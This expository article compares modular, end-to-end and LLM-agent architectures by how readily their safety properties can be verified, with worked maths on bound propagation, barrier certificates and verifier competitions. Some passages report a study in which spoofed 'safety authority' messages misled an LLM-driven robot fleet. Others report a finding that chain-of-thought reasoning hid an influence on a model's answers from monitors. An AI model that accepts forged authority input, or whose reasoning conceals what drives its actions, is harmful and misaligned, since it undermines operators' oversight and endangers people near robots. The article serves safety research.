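# Which architectural choices in agents make safety properties easier to verify

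## What designs are being compared, and what does it mean to verify one?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A robot that carries carts around a warehouse is an agent, and so is a program that reads a person's email and books flights. An agent's architecture is the choice and arrangement of its parts, and these parts can differ considerably from one agent to another. Verifying an agent means establishing, preferably before anyone switches it on, that it will not do certain harmful things.

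How much the architecture matters for this is debatable. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", because separate parts confine faults and strict interfaces between them turn free-form output into commands that a program can check. The argument is sensible, but it is based on design principles and an imagined agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles, and it includes no measurements.

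### One loop, three designs

Every agent runs the same loop. At each step the environment has a state, which includes things like where the robot and the people are and which carts are full. The agent receives an observation, usually a partial and noisy view of that state. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The action changes the state, and the loop begins again. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which state can follow which under each action, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. A run of the system is then a sequence of states, and a question about behaviour becomes a question about which sequences can occur.

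A warehouse robot might have one rule, that it must never enter an aisle while a person is in it. Real warehouses face this problem. Brad Porter, a vice president of Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch that workers who entered the robots' floor used to mark the grid cells where they would be working, so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. Amazon then introduced a vest that signals the wearer's presence. Amazon says that robots near a vest slow down or change route, and stop if they come too close.

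In a modular model-based agent, engineers build perception, a world model, a planner and a controller as separate parts with defined interfaces. Perception turns camera images and vest signals into a map on which aisle 7 is labelled "occupied". The world model predicts where each possible move would put the robot. The planner searches for a route that never enters an aisle with that label, and the controller converts the route into wheel speeds. An outsider can point to the line of code that contains the rule. Most of the possible failures are elsewhere. Perception may label an occupied aisle "empty", or, as Nowaczyk notes of planning agents generally, the plan may become outdated while the robot is still following it.

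An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that maps observations to actions, such as pixels to wheel speeds. Instead of writing the aisle rule into it, engineers train the network on examples of good driving, or penalise it for bad driving, and hope it learns the rule. One recent kind, the vision-language-action model, also takes an instruction in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments with such models on a real robot arm, notes the drawback that their decision process is less transparent than a modular system's. Something in the network may well correspond to "occupied", but no interface exposes it.

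In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses actions, usually calls to software tools. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, holds its memory and carries out the actions. Given the order to bring cart 12 to dock 3, the model might call one tool to look up which aisles are free and another to drive the robot along a named route. The aisle rule could be a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or a check in the harness that runs every time.

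Hardly anyone uses one of these designs alone. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes the typical language-driven robot as a stack of a perception module, a language model that makes abstract plans, a layer that maps those plans to stored skills, and small models that turn the skills into motor commands. In a simulated warehouse in *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), where two robots must avoid moving workers, the language model sets objectives, priorities and constraints, and conventional solvers compute the paths. Commercial robots are moving in the same direction. Amazon announced in June 2026 that the next version of its Proteus cart-carrying robot will take orders in plain language and work out priority, route and timing itself. Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

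An experiment in *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the mixture matters. A language model planned missions for two small robot crews, one made up of a simulated drone and a ground vehicle, the other of a real humanoid and a four-legged robot. The researchers separately varied how much information the model had about the robots' skills and rules, and whether a deterministic program had to approve each action before a robot moved. Better information helped a good deal, but more than 20% of the actions sent to the robots were still invalid. With the program's approval required, the figure was 0%. That result is partly true by construction, since the program refuses exactly the actions that its own rules class as invalid. The 20% figure is more informative because it shows that giving the language model the rules did not ensure that it followed them.

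### Writing the rule down

A safety property is a statement that some defined bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. The aisle rule is a safety property, but "every cart eventually reaches its dock" is instead what computer scientists call a liveness property. The distinction matters in practice because a robot can satisfy the aisle rule by never leaving its charger.

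To check a property, a person or a program needs a specification: the property together with the assumptions about the environment, written precisely enough to leave no room for interpretation. Manganaris and colleagues use a close cousin of the warehouse rule as their teaching example, an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. They write such rules in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for time, among them $\Box$ ("at every step from now on") and $\bigcirc$ ("at the next step"). For an aisle $a$, the warehouse rule might read

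$$\Box\,\big((\neg \mathit{in}_a \wedge \bigcirc \mathit{in}_a) \Rightarrow \neg \mathit{occupied}_a\big)$$

or, in words: whenever the robot is outside the aisle now and inside it at the next step, the aisle has nobody in it now.

Even this short formula settles questions that the English sentence left open. The robot does not violate it if a worker walks into an aisle where the robot already is, or if the two enter at the same moment from opposite ends. The owner could require that the aisle also be empty of people at the next step. A robot that never enters an aisle would still comply, but one that does its job could not guarantee compliance unless the specification adds an assumption about people, for example that nobody walks into an aisle once a robot has signalled that it is about to enter.

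Translating the owner's sentence into the right formula is error-prone, even when a language model does it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The exact figures may not last, since they come from a single benchmark and the review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Mistranslation is still a real danger, because even a flawless proof gives false assurance if the formula is wrong.

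### Why every proof leans on a model

Given a specification, verifying an agent means proving that every run its policy can produce in the environment, from every starting state in some set, satisfies the property. The environment has to be described mathematically, because a proof can't be run on an actual warehouse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative guarantees, explains that without such a description one could verify only relations between the agent's inputs and outputs ("for this image, the output is not *forward*"). The owner cares about outcomes ("the robot does not enter aisle 7 while a person is in it"), and proving those also requires a model of how robots roll, how long they take to brake and how people move.

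Some properties, such as "the software never sends the motors a command above one metre per second", hold in every possible world, so they can be proved without a model of the surroundings. But such properties tend to be about the agent's own outputs, and the aisle rule is about people.

Suppose someone had proved that, under the old Amazon procedure, the traffic planner never routes a robot through a cell that a worker has marked. The theorem would have been correct, but it would not have protected a worker who forgot to mark a cell. The vest removes the assumption that workers remember to mark cells, but adds another, that everyone on the floor wears a working vest and has switched it on. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in reality. For the warehouse, it would include the vests, the braking model, the specification, the computer that runs the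 policy, and the verifier, which is the program that produced or checked the proof.

The verifier belongs on that list because it is sound, meaning that it never calls an unsafe system safe. Sound verifiers do, however, often fail to certify safe systems. Many of them deliberately overestimate where the robot could go (for neural networks, bound propagation is a common way to do this). If the overestimate stays clear of occupied aisles, so does the robot. If it includes part of an occupied aisle, the result is inconclusive, and the owner must compute a tighter estimate or change the design. Much of the difference between architectures is in how often this happens.

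### What the owner can buy

A proof over all cases covers rare runs as thoroughly as common ones. It would show the warehouse owner that, within the model, the robot never drives into an aisle that already has a person in it, whatever the arrangement of carts, people and starting positions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also says that the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. For robots, the problem is often the model. Manganaris and colleagues find that some early methods for neural controllers relied on a simplified, grid-like environment, an assumption they call unrealistic in most cases.

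A statistical bound is weaker but usually takes far less work. The owner runs the robot many times under stated conditions, counts the violations and infers a ceiling on the rate. If the robot makes $n$ independent aisle crossings without a violation, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Ten thousand clean crossings therefore support a bound of 3 in 10,000. For a fleet that makes 50,000 crossings a day, this bound doesn't rule out entering an occupied aisle 15 times daily. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without trouble, and says one may conclude that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The record supports this only weakly, because a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average has a 37%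 chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles.

The bound also holds only for the distribution of situations that the test sampled. The same proposal gives the example of human drivers who get used to automated cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Warehouse workers could similarly learn that robots always stop, and start stepping out in front of them. One partial remedy is to state the numbers for particular kinds of situation, as *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) does for a vehicle that patrols a warehouse with automatic doors, other vehicles and human workers. Another is to combine components. If two sensors each miss a person once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, both miss once in a million. A dark aisle that blinds both would make joint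 failures more common than that.

Run-time detection uses a monitor that watches the robot as it works and raises an alarm or halts it. It guarantees nothing in advance about the policy. The owner learns that a violation has happened, or is about to, only if the monitor can observe the relevant facts. The alarm must also come early enough for the robot to stop. A robot that moves at two metres a second and brakes at one metre per second squared needs two metres to stop, so an alarm at the mouth of the aisle comes too late to prevent the accident. Some monitors therefore forecast the next few seconds, and some, called shields, replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Dantas and colleagues judge run-time monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on LLM agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

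An owner can combine a proof with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions and stops the fleet if one fails, such as when a vest stops transmitting. Searching for violations, which engineers call falsification, is useful for finding bugs, but a search that finds none adds little formal assurance, however long it runs.

### Three measures that can pull apart

Verifiability is how far someone can prove or bound a safety property before the agent acts, and what resources that takes. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the agent's reasoning and behaviour whether it is misbehaving while it runs. The attack surface is the set of inputs and interfaces through which an adversary can influence the agent's actions.

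Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as monitorable if a monitor can use it to accurately predict a chosen property of the agent's actions. This is a stricter test than whether a person can read the reasoning. On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without written reasoning, but almost none of that reasoning mentioned the influence. Monitorability also differs slightly from faithfulness, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines as whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A monitor needs enough information in the text to catch a dangerous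 action, which may be less than a full account of the model's reasoning.

A design can gain on one of these measures and lose on another. Suppose the warehouse owner adds a language model on top of a conventional route planner, so that staff can give orders and read explanations of each robot's route in ordinary language. This probably improves monitorability, but the model now reads messages, some of which may be false. Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, study this arrangement in a simulated warehouse. A message that appears to come from a safety authority reports obstacles that do not exist, and the language model accepts it. The planner then treats the reported cells as blocked and reroutes the fleet. Because the robots reserve their paths one after another in a shared table, the detours spread even to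 robots whose routes went nowhere near the supposed obstacles.

Khalid and Min assume the deception has worked and measure the resulting delay, congestion and missions that appear impossible, rather than how often such messages succeed. In their set-up, the false report never reaches the trusted map, and the planner still keeps the robots from colliding with one another. In the owner's warehouse, a proof of the aisle rule could still hold under this kind of attack, since imaginary obstacles only close aisles. If the owner also let the language model mark aisles as clear, a message that aisle 7 is empty would go straight into the trusted base.

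## How is a neural policy proved safe, and how far does the proof reach?

In one respect, a trained network is easier to analyse than most software, because it consists only of arithmetic. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, usually the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier has access to every weight. Verification is hard because a policy can receive infinitely many inputs, and a network with many ReLUs behaves differently in a huge number of regions of its input space.

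### Bounding the output over a set of inputs

Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed $u$ from one sensor reading $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The owner wants a proof that $u$ never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation sends the whole interval of readings through the network, one layer at a time. Each of the two neurons outputs a value in $[0,1]$, so their sum lies in $[0,2]$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. The real maximum is 1, because no reading makes both neurons positive, but interval arithmetic still adds their separate maximums.

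Straight-line bounds are tighter. For readings between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $u \le 1$. The CROWN method computes lines of this kind for every neuron, and most of the leading verifiers build on it. The bounds are still loose in places, such as at $x=0$, where the network outputs 0 but the bound allows 1. In a deep network, the slack from each layer carries into the bounds for the next.

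### Splitting into cases

The interval method can also succeed if the verifier first splits the problem at $x=0$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero for negative readings and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is zero for positive ones, so $u$ lies in $[0,1]$ in both halves. The two halves cover every reading, which proves that $u \le 1.5$.

Branch and bound repeats this step automatically. The verifier bounds the output, and if the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem, bounds each part, drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. It also tests individual inputs and stops if one breaks the limit, because that input is a counterexample. A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a neuron by treating "its sum is positive" and "its sum is negative" as separate cases. Once it has fixed the sign for every neuron, the network is a linear function on that part, and the verifier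 can find its maximum exactly.

A neuron is undecided if its sum could have either sign for the inputs being considered. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so $k$ of them give up to $2^k$, which is about a thousand for 10 neurons and about $10^{90}$ for 300. Good verifiers can usually avoid checking nearly all of these cases, because many combinations of signs correspond to no input (in the example, one cut decided both neurons) and because a good bound can settle a whole branch at once.

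Deciding whether any input can make a ReLU network's output break a given limit is NP-complete. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one of the field's basic obstacles. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, in this case by running the network on the offending input, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them.

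The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. The puzzle called 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c)$ outputs 1 if the choice breaks that clause and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, the network's output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The annual contest for network verifiers includes 100 puzzles encoded this way, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and these puzzles were evidently easier than that.

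The theory around this result changed on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, published that month by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the refutation and its proof, which a computer checked step by step in the language Lean. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, and any lower bound on verification time that relied on it is now unsupported. NP-completeness still holds, because it means only that the problems can be translated into one another, however hard they turn out to be. An algorithm that runs in less than exponential time can still be far too slow to use.

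### From one decision to a whole journey

The proofs so far concern a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, where a verifier proves that sensor noise within a set bound cannot make the policy choose "forward". They call such proofs step-wise and regard them as the most mature kind. Only three entries in their table of methods cover several steps. The difference matters because a policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still gradually move into a collision.

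To prove safety over a whole journey, the verifier must model the physical system as well as the network. It starts with a set of possible states, such as every position and speed the robot might have at first. It bounds the commands the network could output anywhere in that set, then computes every state those commands could lead to. Those states become the starting set for the next round. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the output as a tube through the space of states, guaranteed to contain every real path. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one.

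Real robots move between decisions, so the verifier must also account for that motion. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's command at the start of each control interval, holds that command constant, and encloses the motion during the interval with polynomials that include an explicit error margin.

Each round takes in the previous round's overestimate and adds its own. For example, let $x$ be a robot's signed distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the policy halves $x$ at each step by commanding a correction of $-x/2$. A ReLU network can compute this correction exactly, as $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $x$ starts in $[-1,1]$, it lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$ after one step. Interval arithmetic puts the correction in $[-0.5,0.5]$, adds that to $[-1,1]$ and gets $[-1.5,1.5]$.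 After ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of the centre, but interval arithmetic can only prove that it is within 58.

The interval calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the link between position and command, which is that a robot on the left always steers right. Straight-line bounds preserve much of that link. In this example they shrink the set by a quarter at each step, so after ten steps it reaches about 0.06, which is still a large overestimate but small enough for a useful proof. To preserve the same link, CROWN-Reach, one of the tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare, passes the command to the physics calculation as a function of the state.

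A verifier could avoid overestimates by tracking every case exactly, but *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the size of the exact description grows with the total number of undecided neurons. That total rises with the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. For example, 20 undecided neurons per decision add up to 1,000 after 50 decisions. The paper's method treats only a limited number of neurons exactly and uses straight-line bounds for the rest.

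### Guarantees without a time limit

A tube that covers five seconds says nothing about the sixth. A barrier certificate removes the time limit by replacing the journey with a condition on each state. It is a function $B$ that gives every state a number, and Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions for it:

1. $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state $x$.
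2. $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state $x$.
3. $\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$ for every state $x$ with $B(x)\ge 0$.

Here $F(x)$ is the direction and speed in which the state moves under the policy, so $\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x)$ is the rate at which $B$ changes along the system's path. $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. On the border, where $B$ is zero, the third condition prevents $B$ from falling. If $B$ starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative, and the system never enters an unsafe state because $B$ is negative in all of them. Where $B$ is positive it may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as $B$ approaches zero.

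For a warehouse robot that brakes at one metre per second squared and is heading for a closed aisle, a natural choice is

$$B(d,v) = d - \tfrac12 v^2$$

where $d$ is the distance to the aisle in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. A robot that starts ten metres away at up to two metres per second has $B \ge 8$, and one that has entered the aisle has a negative $d$ and so a negative $B$. If the network commands an acceleration $a$, then $B$ changes at the rate $-v(1+a)$. At the border the network must command full braking, $a=-1$, which makes the rate exactly zero. Braking at 90% there would fail the condition. The verifier has to bound the network's output over a two-dimensional set of distances and speeds once, and the conclusion holds for as long as the robot runs.

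An engineer can write down $B$ by hand for this robot, but for more complicated systems researchers usually train a second network to serve as the certificate. A verifier looks for states that break the conditions, those states are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because a different function might have worked.

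*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a third condition that requires only *some* permitted command to keep $B$ from falling too fast. This proves that a safe command always exists, but not that a given neural policy will choose it. A proof about the policy has to put the policy's own command into the formula.

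The verifier must check the conditions over the whole region of states, including states that the robot will hardly ever visit. Vertovec and colleagues identify two bottlenecks, the size of the certificate network and the number of state dimensions. A simple check on a grid with 100 points per dimension needs 10,000 points for the two-dimensional robot above and a trillion for a six-dimensional system. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose checking, while the system runs, only the region it could reach in the next few moments, but this no longer guarantees safety before the system starts.

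### What the tools of 2026 can prove

The historical benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the encounter and 300 neurons in six layers. When Guy Katz and colleagues used them to test an early verifier in 2017, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. ACAS Xu is no longer a good measure of what the best verifiers can do. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 questions.

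The field has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second that year. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

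The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026. "Settled" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What one question covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | A range of encounters between two aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
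| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels of one image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (ResNets) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels of one image | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Small changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. VGG-16 is over 30,000 times larger than any of the certificate networks, but each proof about it covers only slight alterations of a single photograph. The certificate proofs cover every state of the system, which is what a robot's owner needs, but those systems have at most six state dimensions. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The two kinds of classifier with unsettled questions are much smaller than VGG-16. The α,β-CROWN team proposed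 the benchmarks for both and removed the easiest questions, so the figures understate what its tool can do with typical ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that benchmark has almost no questions with known counterexamples, so it can't be used to detect a tool that wrongly declares networks safe.

Verifiers can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, received 94, and even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate program can check. An owner could then trust a small checker instead of a large, fast-changing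 verifier.

Proofs about a whole sequence of decisions involve much smaller networks. The closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe had four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. In one benchmark, a car with cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the tools check whether the gap stays large enough for five seconds, or 50 decisions. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The starting states span a narrow range, with both speeds known to within 0.2 metres per second. In a second benchmark, the tools check whether a cart on a spring, with four state variables, stays within bounds for 20 seconds under a network that acts once a second. In a third, a larger network with 500 neurons in one layer steers a simple vehicle for ten seconds, starting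 from a square only 0.05 units wide.

These are useful test problems, but a warehouse shift lasts eight hours and involves dozens of robots and people. Small differences in the model also matter. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system. Sasaki and colleagues say that verifying networks inside physical systems remains a key challenge, and that current methods do not extend to the very large networks used in many real applications.

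### When the input is a picture

The policies in these closed-loop problems receive a few meaningful numbers, such as a distance and a speed, while an end-to-end policy that works from a camera receives thousands of pixels. The extra dimensions make the computation harder, but the main problem is that nobody can write the specification. "The gap is less than ten metres" is a simple inequality, but no one has a formula for the set of all images in which a person is standing in aisle 7, in any clothes, posture and light, perhaps half hidden behind a cart.

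The most common substitute is to prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't change the network's answer. This property is precise, but it covers only noise in one picture. Even this can't always be proved. On a 2026 benchmark of 45 such questions about traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The MetaRoom benchmark tests camera movement, which is closer to what happens to a robot. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to work out how each pixel could change when the camera shifts or turns slightly. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs. The shifts, however, are around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot driving at two metres per second covers in five millionths of a second.

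A third approach replaces the camera with a network trained to generate images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would show. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 questions about it in 2026. This gives the proof a manageable input and a meaningful specification, but the proof assumes that the generator is accurate. For example, it doesn't cover glare on wet tarmac if the generator never draws it.

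Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave images out of the proof. They assume that the state estimated from the camera image differs from the true state by at most a fixed amount, and prove safety for every error within that limit. They note that the limit can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs, though this makes the analysis more pessimistic. The approach is reasonable for an aircraft's distance from the centre line. It works less well for the aisle rule, where the error that matters is reporting an occupied aisle as empty. If the limit includes this error, any aisle reported as empty could be occupied, so safety can be proved only if the robot stays out of all aisles. Otherwise, the proof assumes that perception never misses a person, and the evidence for that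 has to come from testing.

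## Which features of a network make the proof cheaper?

The amount of computation a proof takes depends on the network as well as the verifier. Engineers can reduce it by training or building the network so that the verifier has less to check, or by replacing the network after training with something simpler.

### Fewer undecided neurons

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on faster branch and bound, notes that the worst-case number of cases grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so removing even a few of them shrinks the search by a large factor. Removing inputs has a similar effect for verifiers that split the input ranges.

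The simplest approach is to make the network smaller. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the α,β-CROWN team cut the vision transformers in the annual competition to two or three layers. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Both operations rescale the numbers inside the network. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from each input, whereas batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step.

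A network can also have fewer undecided neurons without being smaller. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls a neuron stable, the opposite of undecided, if it is on (its sum is positive) for every input the specification allows, or off for every one. Training for stability goes back to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), whose method made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from ordinary regularisation.

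*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version. For each training picture, the algorithm searches nearby pictures for the one that most changes the activity inside the network, then adds a penalty for that change. Whether a neuron is on or off provides no usable gradient for training, so the penalty instead compares the directions of two lists of neuron sums, one for each picture.

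They tested this on networks that read handwritten digits, giving the verifier, α,β-CROWN, two minutes per picture. When every pixel could change by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, 69% of the neurons in the largest network were stable under the new method, compared with at most 17% under three other training methods. The verifier proved the answer unchanged for 46% of pictures with the new method and at most 2% with the others. When pixels could change by up to 0.3, it proved this for no pictures with any version of this network. Just over half of the neurons were still stable under the new method, but the rest left too many cases to check.

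If all of a network's neurons were stable over the whole set of states, the network would be a linear function there, which is too simple for most control tasks. The training methods therefore aim for stability in small neighbourhoods, and a verifier that needs to cover a large region still has to divide it. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* uses this division by detecting neurons that become stable within one part of the input set.

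### A limit on how fast outputs change

A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

Suppose a network answers yes when $f(x)$ is positive and no when it is negative, and its output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input. The answer can't flip until the output has moved by $|f(x)|$, so it is the same for every input within a distance of $|f(x)|/K$. For example, if the output is 0.6 and $K=2$, no input change smaller than 0.3 can flip the answer. Given $K$, this proof takes one run of the network and one division.

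Finding a small $K$ that is certainly correct is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, even if the network's outputs change slowly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building the network from operations that never stretch distances. The weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect, and training keeps them orthogonal. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network.

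This restricts the architecture considerably. Image networks usually mix neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. They therefore use shifts. They also leave out transformers' attention mechanism because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

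For a controller, a Lipschitz bound lets a finite number of checks cover a continuous range. If a robot's commanded speed changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of distance, checking it every ten centimetres determines the speed at every point in between to within 0.025 metres per second. The number of points to check still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Outputs that only rise

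Monotonicity can avoid that growth. A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. For example, a robot's stopping distance rises with its speed and load. For speeds up to 2 metres per second and loads up to 300 kilograms, the stopping distance is longest at 2 metres per second with 300 kilograms, so no other combination needs checking. In general, a monotone function's output is lowest when all inputs are at their minimum and highest when all are at their maximum. With 100 inputs, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations of minimum and maximum values, but checking these two gives the exact output range.

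Engineers can train a network freely and then try to prove that it is monotone. Some questions in the 2026 competition test this approach, including a set from Collins Aerospace about networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Engineers can also avoid the need for a proof by building monotonicity into the network, for instance by allowing no negative weights.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the idea to barrier certificates. They assume that the system is monotone, so that a higher state now leads to a higher state at the next step, and that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. In a road network, for example, more cars now mean more cars later, and too many cars on any segment is unsafe. They prove that, under these assumptions, a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, so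 restricting the search to monotone certificates doesn't exclude any safe system.

Their certificate $B$ is low for safe states and high for unsafe ones. They cover the state space with boxes, each with a lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and a highest corner $\overline{x}$. With $f$ as the function that gives the next state, and three thresholds $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$, the simplest version of their conditions is:

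1. $B(\overline{x}) \le \gamma$ for every box that covers starting states.
2. $B(\underline{x}) \ge \eta$ for every box that covers unsafe states.
3. For every box, if $B(\underline{x}) \le \delta$, then $B(f(\overline{x})) \le \delta$.

Checking the corners is enough. If a state $x$ has $B(x)\le\delta$, then $B$ is also at most $\delta$ at the lowest corner of its box, so the third condition applies to that box. The next state from $x$ is no higher than the next state from the highest corner, so $B$ is at most $\delta$ at the next state from $x$ too. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, where $B$ is at least $\eta$. If there are disturbances, the check uses the largest one.

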